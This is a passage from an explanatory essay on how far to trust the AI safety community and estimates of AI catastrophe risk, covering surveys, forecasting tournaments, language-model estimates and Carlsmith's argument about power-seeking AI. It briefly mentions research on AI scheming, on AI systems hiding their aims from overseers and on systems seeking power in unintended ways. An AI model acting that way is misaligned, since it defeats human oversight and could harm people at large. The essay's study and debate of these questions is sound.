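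The community's own members have described many of these problems. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project published by the research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, what mistakes their movement had made. Nine thought it had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular. Four said that many members did not think enough for themselves, and one of them, Alex Turner, worried about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers.

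Cotra, also one of the 17 interviewees, criticised groups that kept their research secret for fear of helping AI developers. She took secrecy as a sign of poor work, because secret research gets little criticism from people with other perspectives. Another interviewee suspected that the community's insularity was deliberate and that some members did not want to deal with outsiders they thought stupid.

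Evan Hubinger defended the early reliance on theory by saying that researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, so theoretical work was the best they could do. This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it also means many early members joined because of arguments nobody could yet test.

The interviews show that these complaints exist, but not how widely members share them. The interviewer chose people for their seniority and variety of opinions, and did not ask everyone about every complaint. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

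Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports on the same problems. It describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and go out with one another, and who often know the people deciding on their grants. Much of the field's money comes from donors connected to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which gives the publication a reason to criticize the community less, so the article's criticism deserves some extra weight.

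Many AI safety researchers publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a more selective site linked to it, rather than in journals. Even professional alignment researchers can join the Forum only after existing members come to trust their work. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual academic venues. One common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

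Speed is a better excuse for skipping peer review. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then newer models may have replaced the ones it studied. Academic reviewing is also working badly, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. But researchers can publish quickly and still ask hostile outsiders to check their work.

That check matters most for experiments on scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Transformer quotes a paper that compares this research to attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper takes the danger seriously, but it warns that most of the evidence that AI misbehaves comes from a small, overlapping set of researchers who already expect it to. Ten papers from the same circle may share the same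 mistake, so they are weaker evidence than ten papers by researchers with no ties to each other. The findings could still be correct, and outsiders can test them by repeating the experiments.

### Signs of independent thought

A pure cascade would produce much more uniform opinions than the community has. Estimates at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%. In the FAR.AI interviews, seven people broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two rejected it. The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard views. When asked whether the community should put more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, summit attendees gave an average answer of −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). People who were only repeating the movement's original fear would be unlikely to answer that way, although some attendees may have read the question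 as asking how to divide a fixed budget.

The disagreement has a limit, since nobody in the summit's published results gave a figure below 5%. Members seem to have judged the size of the danger independently, but selection ensured that nearly all of them thought it large enough to work on. Their arguments with one another can help an outsider judge whether the risk is closer to 10% or 50%, but are less help in judging whether it is closer to 10% or 0.01%.

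Members also publish doubts about their own motives. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a mathematician and computer scientist who already had respect and well-paid skills admits that the only thing left to want was "cosmic significance", which work on AI risk seemed to offer. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes how its writer avoided reaching any conclusion for fear of concluding that AI risk did not matter. Both posts, which appeared on the community's main forums, are evidence that members can criticise the community in public and that the pressures its critics describe affect at least some people.

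The strongest evidence of independence comes from people who worried about AI catastrophe before doing so was respectable. Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that for most of his career, human extinction was taboo in machine learning and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. In the queue model, someone who goes against the crowd reveals more than someone who joins it, because weak evidence would not have persuaded them to do so.

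Early dissenters may also just enjoy dissent. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was a fringe topic when he took it up. People who had been right about one unpopular idea could become too ready to believe another. Their early concern is still stronger evidence for an outsider than the concern of people joining now, because a career in AI safety no longer requires much courage. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a leading training programme for AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

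Bengio's agreement may not be fully independent of the AI safety community, even though he and Hinton both built their reputations in mainstream machine learning. Krueger was already worried about AI catastrophe when he went to study under Bengio, so the community's members had some opportunity to influence Bengio. But Bengio could judge the technical claims for himself, which makes his agreement stronger evidence than a new recruit's.

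### The same test for sceptics

For years, researchers in university machine-learning departments agreed that extinction was not worth discussing, and their agreement had many of the same weaknesses as the safety community's. When Krueger entered the field, he hoped that experts would have good reasons not to be concerned, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". A student who saw that no senior researcher worried about extinction might have assumed that they had examined and rejected the idea. Each student who kept quiet then made the consensus look stronger to the next one.

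In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger also says his deep-learning colleagues dismissed Stuart Russell as a specialist in "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the approaches that came before machine learning. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and began warning about uncontrolled systems more than a decade ago. A background in older methods is a reason to doubt his knowledge of neural networks, but it does not rebut his argument about machines that pursue the wrong goal. Krueger is a campaigner recalling his opponents, and they might describe those years differently. Still, if raising these concerns was taboo, other researchers' silence is not evidence that they were unworried, because they would have kept quiet either way.

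Selection also shaped opinion in academia. People who expect AI to do great harm are less likely to make a career of building it, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions this as a reason why researchers' estimates might be too low. Academics who became worried often moved to companies or nonprofits, leaving a less worried group behind. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had been suspicious, as people are of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". That suspicion would have kept out good arguments as well as bad ones.

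Companies can also distort the apparent balance of opinion. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. If so, an outsider who counted OpenAI's publications would get too optimistic a picture, just as someone who counted Alignment Forum posts would probably get too pessimistic a picture.

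Sceptics are still at a disadvantage in the supply of arguments, because an academic who thought the whole subject silly had no reason to spend five years refuting it. The best case against catastrophe may therefore not exist in writing. Funders could correct this by paying capable sceptics to work on the question full time. Until somebody does, the scarcity of detailed rebuttals is only weak evidence that people worried about AI catastrophe are right.

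### Is the community like a cult?

Comparisons with cults and religions usually rest on a few similarities. A fair comparison has to include the differences:

| Feature of some cults and religions | AI safety community |
|---|---|
| Belief in a coming apocalypse or utopia | Matches: many members expect superintelligence to bring one or the other |
| Members live, work and find partners within the group | Matches in parts of London and the Bay Area |
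| Special vocabulary | Matches: "p(doom)" and "x-risk" put off some outsiders |
| Revered founders | Partly matches: many researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field |
| A doctrine that all members must accept | Does not match: estimates range from 5% to 95% |
| A ban on criticising the group | Does not match: members publish criticism on its own forums |
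| Authority based on revelation | Does not match: members offer arguments and experiments |

The community's vocabulary has little bearing on whether its members are right, since doctors and sailors have their own words too. Its close social ties matter more. Someone who stops believing in the danger could lose friends, a job and perhaps a partner, and so has a reason to keep believing or at least to keep quiet. But these ties only weaken members' agreement as evidence, as deference and selection already do. A critic who has discounted the agreement for deference and selection should not discount it again because the group also resembles a cult.

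The comparison is most uncomfortable when applied to recruitment. Some people who attended early rationality workshops and camps connected to the community have said that spending days away from ordinary life made participants unusually open to strange ideas. That openness would extend to true and false ideas alike, so a conversion at such an event is poor evidence that the belief is true. It would be better evidence if the person still held the belief after several months at home among friends who disagreed.

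The differences in the table affect whether the group can correct its mistakes. A member who thinks the risk is 5% can argue with one who thinks it is 95%, and an outsider can repeat a published experiment and report that it failed. Prophecies that rest on revelation can't be corrected in either way. The prediction about superintelligence is harder to correct than an experimental result because members have to judge it mainly by argument, often among people who already agree with them.

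## How far can estimates of the risk be trusted?

Estimates from inside the AI safety community depend so heavily on who joins it that researchers have looked elsewhere for better estimates. They have asked people with a record of good forecasting, thousands of AI researchers and, most recently, AI systems. Individual answers still range from 0% to 100%. Part of this spread reflects real disagreement about AI, and part comes from how the question is worded, who is asked and how catastrophe is defined.

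### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt to estimate the risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, as well as superforecasters, who were selected for their exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most questions in those earlier tournaments were about politics and economics and resolved within a couple of years.

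*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes how participants gave probabilities, explained them and spent four months trying to persuade one another. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

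In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

Neither group is clearly more credible than the other. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts did about equally well on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. The experts knew more about their subjects, but they were an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also dropped out more often (51%, compared with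 19% of the superforecasters), so those who remained were people willing to spend months debating existential risk. Their 3% estimate is therefore not fully independent of the AI safety community's estimates.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A general tendency to expect the worst would produce this pattern, but so would a considered view that governments handle new dangers badly. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgment, or they may have had typical opinions, which would let them predict other people's answers by assuming that others agreed with them.

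### One question, two formats

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These figures are close to the experts' 6% and 3%.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, several of them very small. A person has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, for instance, and a random newborn has about a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president of the United States. The researchers then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

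Taken literally, the second set of answers means that humanity is less likely to die out this century than a random baby is to become president. Few people would defend that after thinking about it. But the first set is no more trustworthy, because someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% or 2% just because those are the smallest percentages people normally use. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more.

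An employee of the institute, commenting personally on its announcement, guessed that the tournament's participants would be less affected by the new format, because most of the experts already had opinions about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the effect is so large that even a much smaller one could matter. If the new format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become 0.003%, a figure most sceptics could accept.

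### What AI researchers said

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the largest survey of the people who build AI. In October 2023 they contacted everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent who was asked about extinction saw one of three questions. All three were about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but they differed in the cause or the period:

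| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be a more likely cause than all of them together. Yet the median estimate from researchers asked about loss of control was twice as high as the median from those asked about AI advances in general. Nobody saw both questions, so the estimates are inconsistent only as a group. The same gap appeared in a smaller survey in 2022, so it is probably not due to chance. A likely explanation is that naming a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

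The choice between the median and the mean matters as much as the wording of the question. On the general question, half the researchers put the risk at 5% or less, but a minority gave such high figures that the mean was 16%. A journalist could accurately report either figure as the researchers' estimate.

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people also depend on the wording. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date for the same 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Expertise in AI evidently doesn't protect people from framing effects, though nobody has shown that AI experts are as susceptible to them as the college graduates were.

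Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Those worried about AI may have been more willing to answer, so Grace and colleagues described the survey vaguely in the invitation and offered $50 for completing it. They also looked for signs that the people who answered held unusual views, and found none large enough to change the results much. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If nobody who ignored the invitation would have put it that high, the share among all the researchers contacted could be as low as 6% (0.15 × 0.41). That is very unlikely, but when a survey's response rate is this low, its answers alone can't rule it out.

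Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The difference may arise because worried people think about the question more.

### The experts' estimates in 2026

Opinions from 2022 and 2023 are old by the standards of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its threshold for a catastrophe, which was close to the tournament's, was AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

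The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the medians with no scenario attached:

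| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about how capable AI will become. Two people who accept every figure in the table could still give different overall estimates if one expects slow progress and the other rapid progress. Recent events favour the rapid scenario more than forecasters expected. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that earlier in the summer top forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Experts who have since become more confident of rapid progress should raise their overall estimate towards 10%, unless they have also learned something reassuring.

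The table doesn't show that speeding up AI would multiply the danger by five. Alexander uses an election as an example. People may expect a bad economy if the Democrats win, but only because a bad economy would help the Democrats to win. Similarly, AI might progress rapidly because governments had chosen not to regulate it, and the lack of regulation could be what made a catastrophe more likely. But the experts, optimists and pessimists alike, did give a direct reason to fear rapid progress, which is that it would leave governments and society less time to adapt.

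For the same threshold and date, the tournament's AI experts estimated 12% in 2022, and the panel's experts estimated 5% four years later. The estimates probably differ mainly because the two groups contained different people. AI had become far more powerful in the meantime, so it would be surprising if experts had simply become less worried.

The institute's summary omits the superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe of this size but includes them for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance of that at 70%, above the experts' 62% and twice the public's 35%. The low estimates of extinction risk that superforecasters gave in 2022 therefore don't seem to come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

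### How the definition changes the number

A looser definition of catastrophe can make a remote danger a probable one. In a study of 272 international AI experts, an event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts picked out dangers for the next five years from 24 areas of AI risk. If governments and companies carried on as usual, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% in 18 of the 24 areas.

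If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The risks are not independent, since one event could count in several areas, so the combined chance should be lower, but it would still be far above the panel's 0.3% by 2030.

The two results hardly conflict, because they concern disasters of very different sizes. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 800 times a million, and a disaster that costs $100 billion need not kill anyone. In 2025 alone, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI. The study also used averages rather than medians, and a few very high answers can raise an average considerably.

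Even specialists confuse different definitions of catastrophe. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute quotes this as his estimate of the chance of human extinction, then compares it with experts' estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies. Averaging these figures would combine estimates of different outcomes.

### What AI systems answer

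In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that combines forecasts from four leading AI models. At launch, the combined forecast was a 6% chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 and a 12.3% chance by 2100, both higher than the human experts' medians. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

By July, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. This is a good reason to consult such models about questions that will soon have answers. It gives less support to their forecasts about 2100, for the same reason that the superforecasters' record gives less support to theirs.

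In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

The models' agreement is less impressive than it looks because they are far from being 241 independent judges. They learn from much the same text, which includes published surveys and the estimates of well-known people. They referred to experts, polls or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by how developers train the models to behave. Giving the models more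 time to reason barely changed their estimates.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, and this explanation doesn't account for that so easily. The typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. The higher estimates could reflect something about AI that weaker models miss, or greater exposure to what worried people write. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published ones out of the training data. Until someone does this, a writer who cites the models' 10% to support a human expert's 10% may only be repeating the expert's estimate.

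### The case against using any number

Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton has called an estimate of 10% "not unreasonable" but has also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the second point in full in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object that governments may restrict people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to those restricted, such as companies that want to release their models openly. They don't object to researchers making such forecasts, or in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

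People usually justify a probability by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice doesn't change the estimate much. It matters more for political events. In 2015, no country had ever left the euro, so a forecaster estimating the chance of a Greek exit could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

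People have suggested basing estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI on the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. In 2022, Jean-Marc Salotti used craters on the Moon to calculate that the chance of an extinction-sized asteroid hitting Earth in the next century was about 1 in 300 million. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as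 much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts and has no bearing on whether people would stay in control of the AI.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which was below the median superforecaster's estimate. Their written explanations contained few quantitative models. Some participants speculated that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and others that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

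### Could a track record settle it?

We often trust people who can't explain their judgments if they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor give a mathematical argument against doing so for rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters know the exact probabilities of many events, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster reports every probability honestly, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

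Her habit of giving one-in-a-million risks a 1% chance affects only about 1 event in 100. Even then it usually lowers her score very little, because the event doesn't happen and she gave a 99% chance that it wouldn't. A common scoring rule takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under this rule she loses about 0.01 on each of those events, which averages to about 0.0001 across all her forecasts. Luck changes the score of a single forecast by around 0.3, so it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was the worse forecaster, even though she overstates these risks by a factor of 10,000.

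This argument depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose we tested her only on 1,000 independent one-in-a-million events. She gives each a 1% chance, so she should expect about ten to happen. If she were right, the chance that none happened would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, so a record of no disasters would be strong evidence that her estimates were too high. We can therefore detect exaggerated estimates of rare risks in principle, provided that there are enough similar risks to check.

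No one can test forecasts of AI catastrophe over a thousand trials. But forecasters can also predict smaller AI disasters, which Harford counts as an advantage of the Automated AI Risk Outlook. It covers disasters that kill about a thousand people or more, and events of about that size may happen often enough to show which forecasters exaggerate. A forecaster could still be right about accidents that kill thousands and wrong about superintelligence, because a system that deliberately hid its intentions might cause no small disasters first.

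Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to err on the high side. Even an honest forecaster who can't decide between 0.01% and 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one. They suggest that the median of a person's range may be closer to what we mean by a "true belief". But the average is the right figure for deciding what to do. If a bridge's risk of collapse is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, anyone who drives across it faces a risk of about 0.5%.

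### Does doubt about the numbers favour a low one?

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act, and not knowing the probability isn't enough to justify either choice. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth its price if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, because half of 0.2% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if it has never made an estimate. It might have other reasons for refusing, such as a belief that the safeguard would not work or that it would violate people's rights.

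Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves when they write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of the essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to give their reasons in a later essay, but their claim still compares probabilities, and it needs support as much as their opponents' claims do.

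They also discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why forecasters might underestimate it, arguing that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their figures. That is a reasonable rule for making laws, but it doesn't help us estimate the size of the risk. If forecasts are unreliable, we have reason to distrust a high estimate, but not to conclude that the risk is low.

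Sceptics can reply that a low figure is the natural starting point for any disaster that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI extinction with aliens landing on Earth, a risk nobody would take seriously just because someone had put a number on it. But how low the starting point should be again depends on the reference class. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never occurred in n trials, gives 1 ÷ (n + 2). If AI belongs with the 20 most transformative technologies in history, none of which wiped out humanity, the formula gives 1 in 22, or 4.5%. If it belongs with 1,000 important inventions, the formula gives about 0.1%. We can't tell from the historical record which class is right, and the record could never have included human extinction, because nobody would be left to consult it.

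Forecasters may also give low estimates because they expect people to take precautions. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If we were certain to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that we needn't bother deflecting it. In the 2026 panel, some experts doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first. If politicians did nothing because of these experts' low estimates, they would undermine one of the assumptions behind them. To be useful, an estimate has to come with its assumptions about precautions, and most p(doom) figures don't.

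### Ranges instead of single numbers

Imprecise probability is a middle option between trusting one number and refusing to use any. Someone who thinks the evidence can't single out one figure represents her belief as a range, such as 0.5% to 10%, without claiming that any point in it is more likely than another. She then checks how each policy would do across the whole range.

The $1 billion safeguard is worth its price at any risk above 0.2%, so she can support it without settling on a number between 0.5% and 10%. A measure that reduced the risk by the same amount but cost $20 billion would be worth its price only if the risk were above 4%. The range extends both above and below 4%, so she can't judge this measure from the range alone. She might then ask how bad each kind of mistake would be, or whether she could reverse the policy later.

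Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice is close to this. They want policies that suit a range of estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader who asked about uncertainty also wanted these policies to help on balance if the risk is high. That is a fair addition, because a policy that does no harm if the danger is imaginary could still be far too weak if it is real.

Choosing the ends of a range still takes judgment. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%, would not accept 0.5% as the bottom. If the range extended down to his figure, even the $1 billion safeguard would not be worth its cost at the lower end. Extending it up to Hinton's 20% would strengthen the case for the expensive measure.

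Wide ranges also narrow slowly as evidence comes in. If estimates range from 0.01% to 10% and a new experiment doubles the odds of danger, the bottom rises to 0.02% and the top to about 18%. The top is still about 900 times the bottom, compared with 1,000 times before. To narrow the range substantially, someone has to find evidence that people at one end can't explain, or show that the argument behind their figure is wrong.

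## Do many-step arguments about the future deserve belief?

The case for AI catastrophe has several steps, and its conclusion follows only if all of them are true. If there are six steps, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all six are true is only 53%. Sceptics suspect that people overlook this because the steps make a good story. Some people who are concerned about AI catastrophe reply that dividing a danger into steps is a way of making it look small.

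### Why details are convincing

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. That answer fits the description of Linda better, and people tend to judge how probable something is by how well it fits a description.

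Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem in a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although its question required both events to happen. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one question, so the first group could not have taken its question to exclude an invasion.

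Sceptics can accuse people who fear AI of the same mistake. The darker ending of *AI 2027*, for example, specifies the weapons and the date. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable. If it had ten details, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of them all coming true would be 1 in 1,024. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Burdensome Details*, where he interrupts an imaginary forecast of an arms race to ask how anyone knows that the other country will be China.

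This is a good reason not to believe the whole scenario, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, and the chance of a catastrophe includes all of them. It can therefore be reasonable to worry about one without being able to predict how it would happen.

A detailed story can also reveal a possibility people had missed. If the forecasters in the first group had not thought of an invasion of Poland, their estimate may have been too low. Readers of *AI 2027* have reason to raise their estimates if it shows them a new way for things to go wrong, but not if it only makes a familiar one more vivid.

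### Carlsmith's six premises

Estimating the probability of every step is one way to avoid being persuaded by a good story alone. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The report considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or military strategy. In its argument, the following six premises all come true by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column multiplies the probabilities up to that point.

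| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
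| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the premise about difficulty only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them. He gave the premise about humanity losing power the same probability because systems that had done $1 trillion of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, would still be very far from controlling the world, and people might manage to stop them at that point.

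Small changes to the premises' probabilities make a large difference to the result. Raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives about 1.6%, a difference of a factor of eight. Yet hardly anyone could show that one of these premises deserves 50% rather than 40%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he wrote that his main estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

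In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He does not seem to have published new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed his mind about.

Progress in AI since then is relevant mainly to the first two premises. Someone who now considers both certain but keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets 9.9%. To reach 50% or 0.01%, that person would have to disagree with him about how hard it is to build safe systems or what happens when systems fail.

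Other people have put their own figures into the argument. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, chose his without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, but wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he would now say something more like 4%. The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed the report, gave the premise about difficulty a probability of 0.1% and put the overall risk at 0.00002%. Comparing the figures for each premise helps show where people disagree, although multiplying them can't settle the disagreement.

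They are especially informative in the case of the superforecasters who reviewed the report. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gives their combined estimates:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Hard to make safe | 40% | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
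| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. But given those three, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from the last three premises, which concern how much damage the systems would do, whether people would contain it, and whether losing power would be a catastrophe.

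Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He did not find their written arguments very persuasive, and he thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics, where a good forecasting record matters less.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the superforecasters' six figures gives an overall risk of about 0.2%, but they estimated it at 1%. Group medians don't have to multiply to the median overall estimate, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that any forecaster was inconsistent. But we would also expect a gap like this if people underestimate the probabilities of separate steps.

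In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that this happens often. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and given him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

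Yudkowsky grants that a low estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in 2015. He thinks Silver's mistake was to judge the later stages as though Trump were still the weak candidate he had seemed at the start. A Trump who had won the early contests would be much stronger. In general, the probability of a later step should be estimated for a world where all the earlier steps have happened, and people find it hard to imagine how different that world would be.

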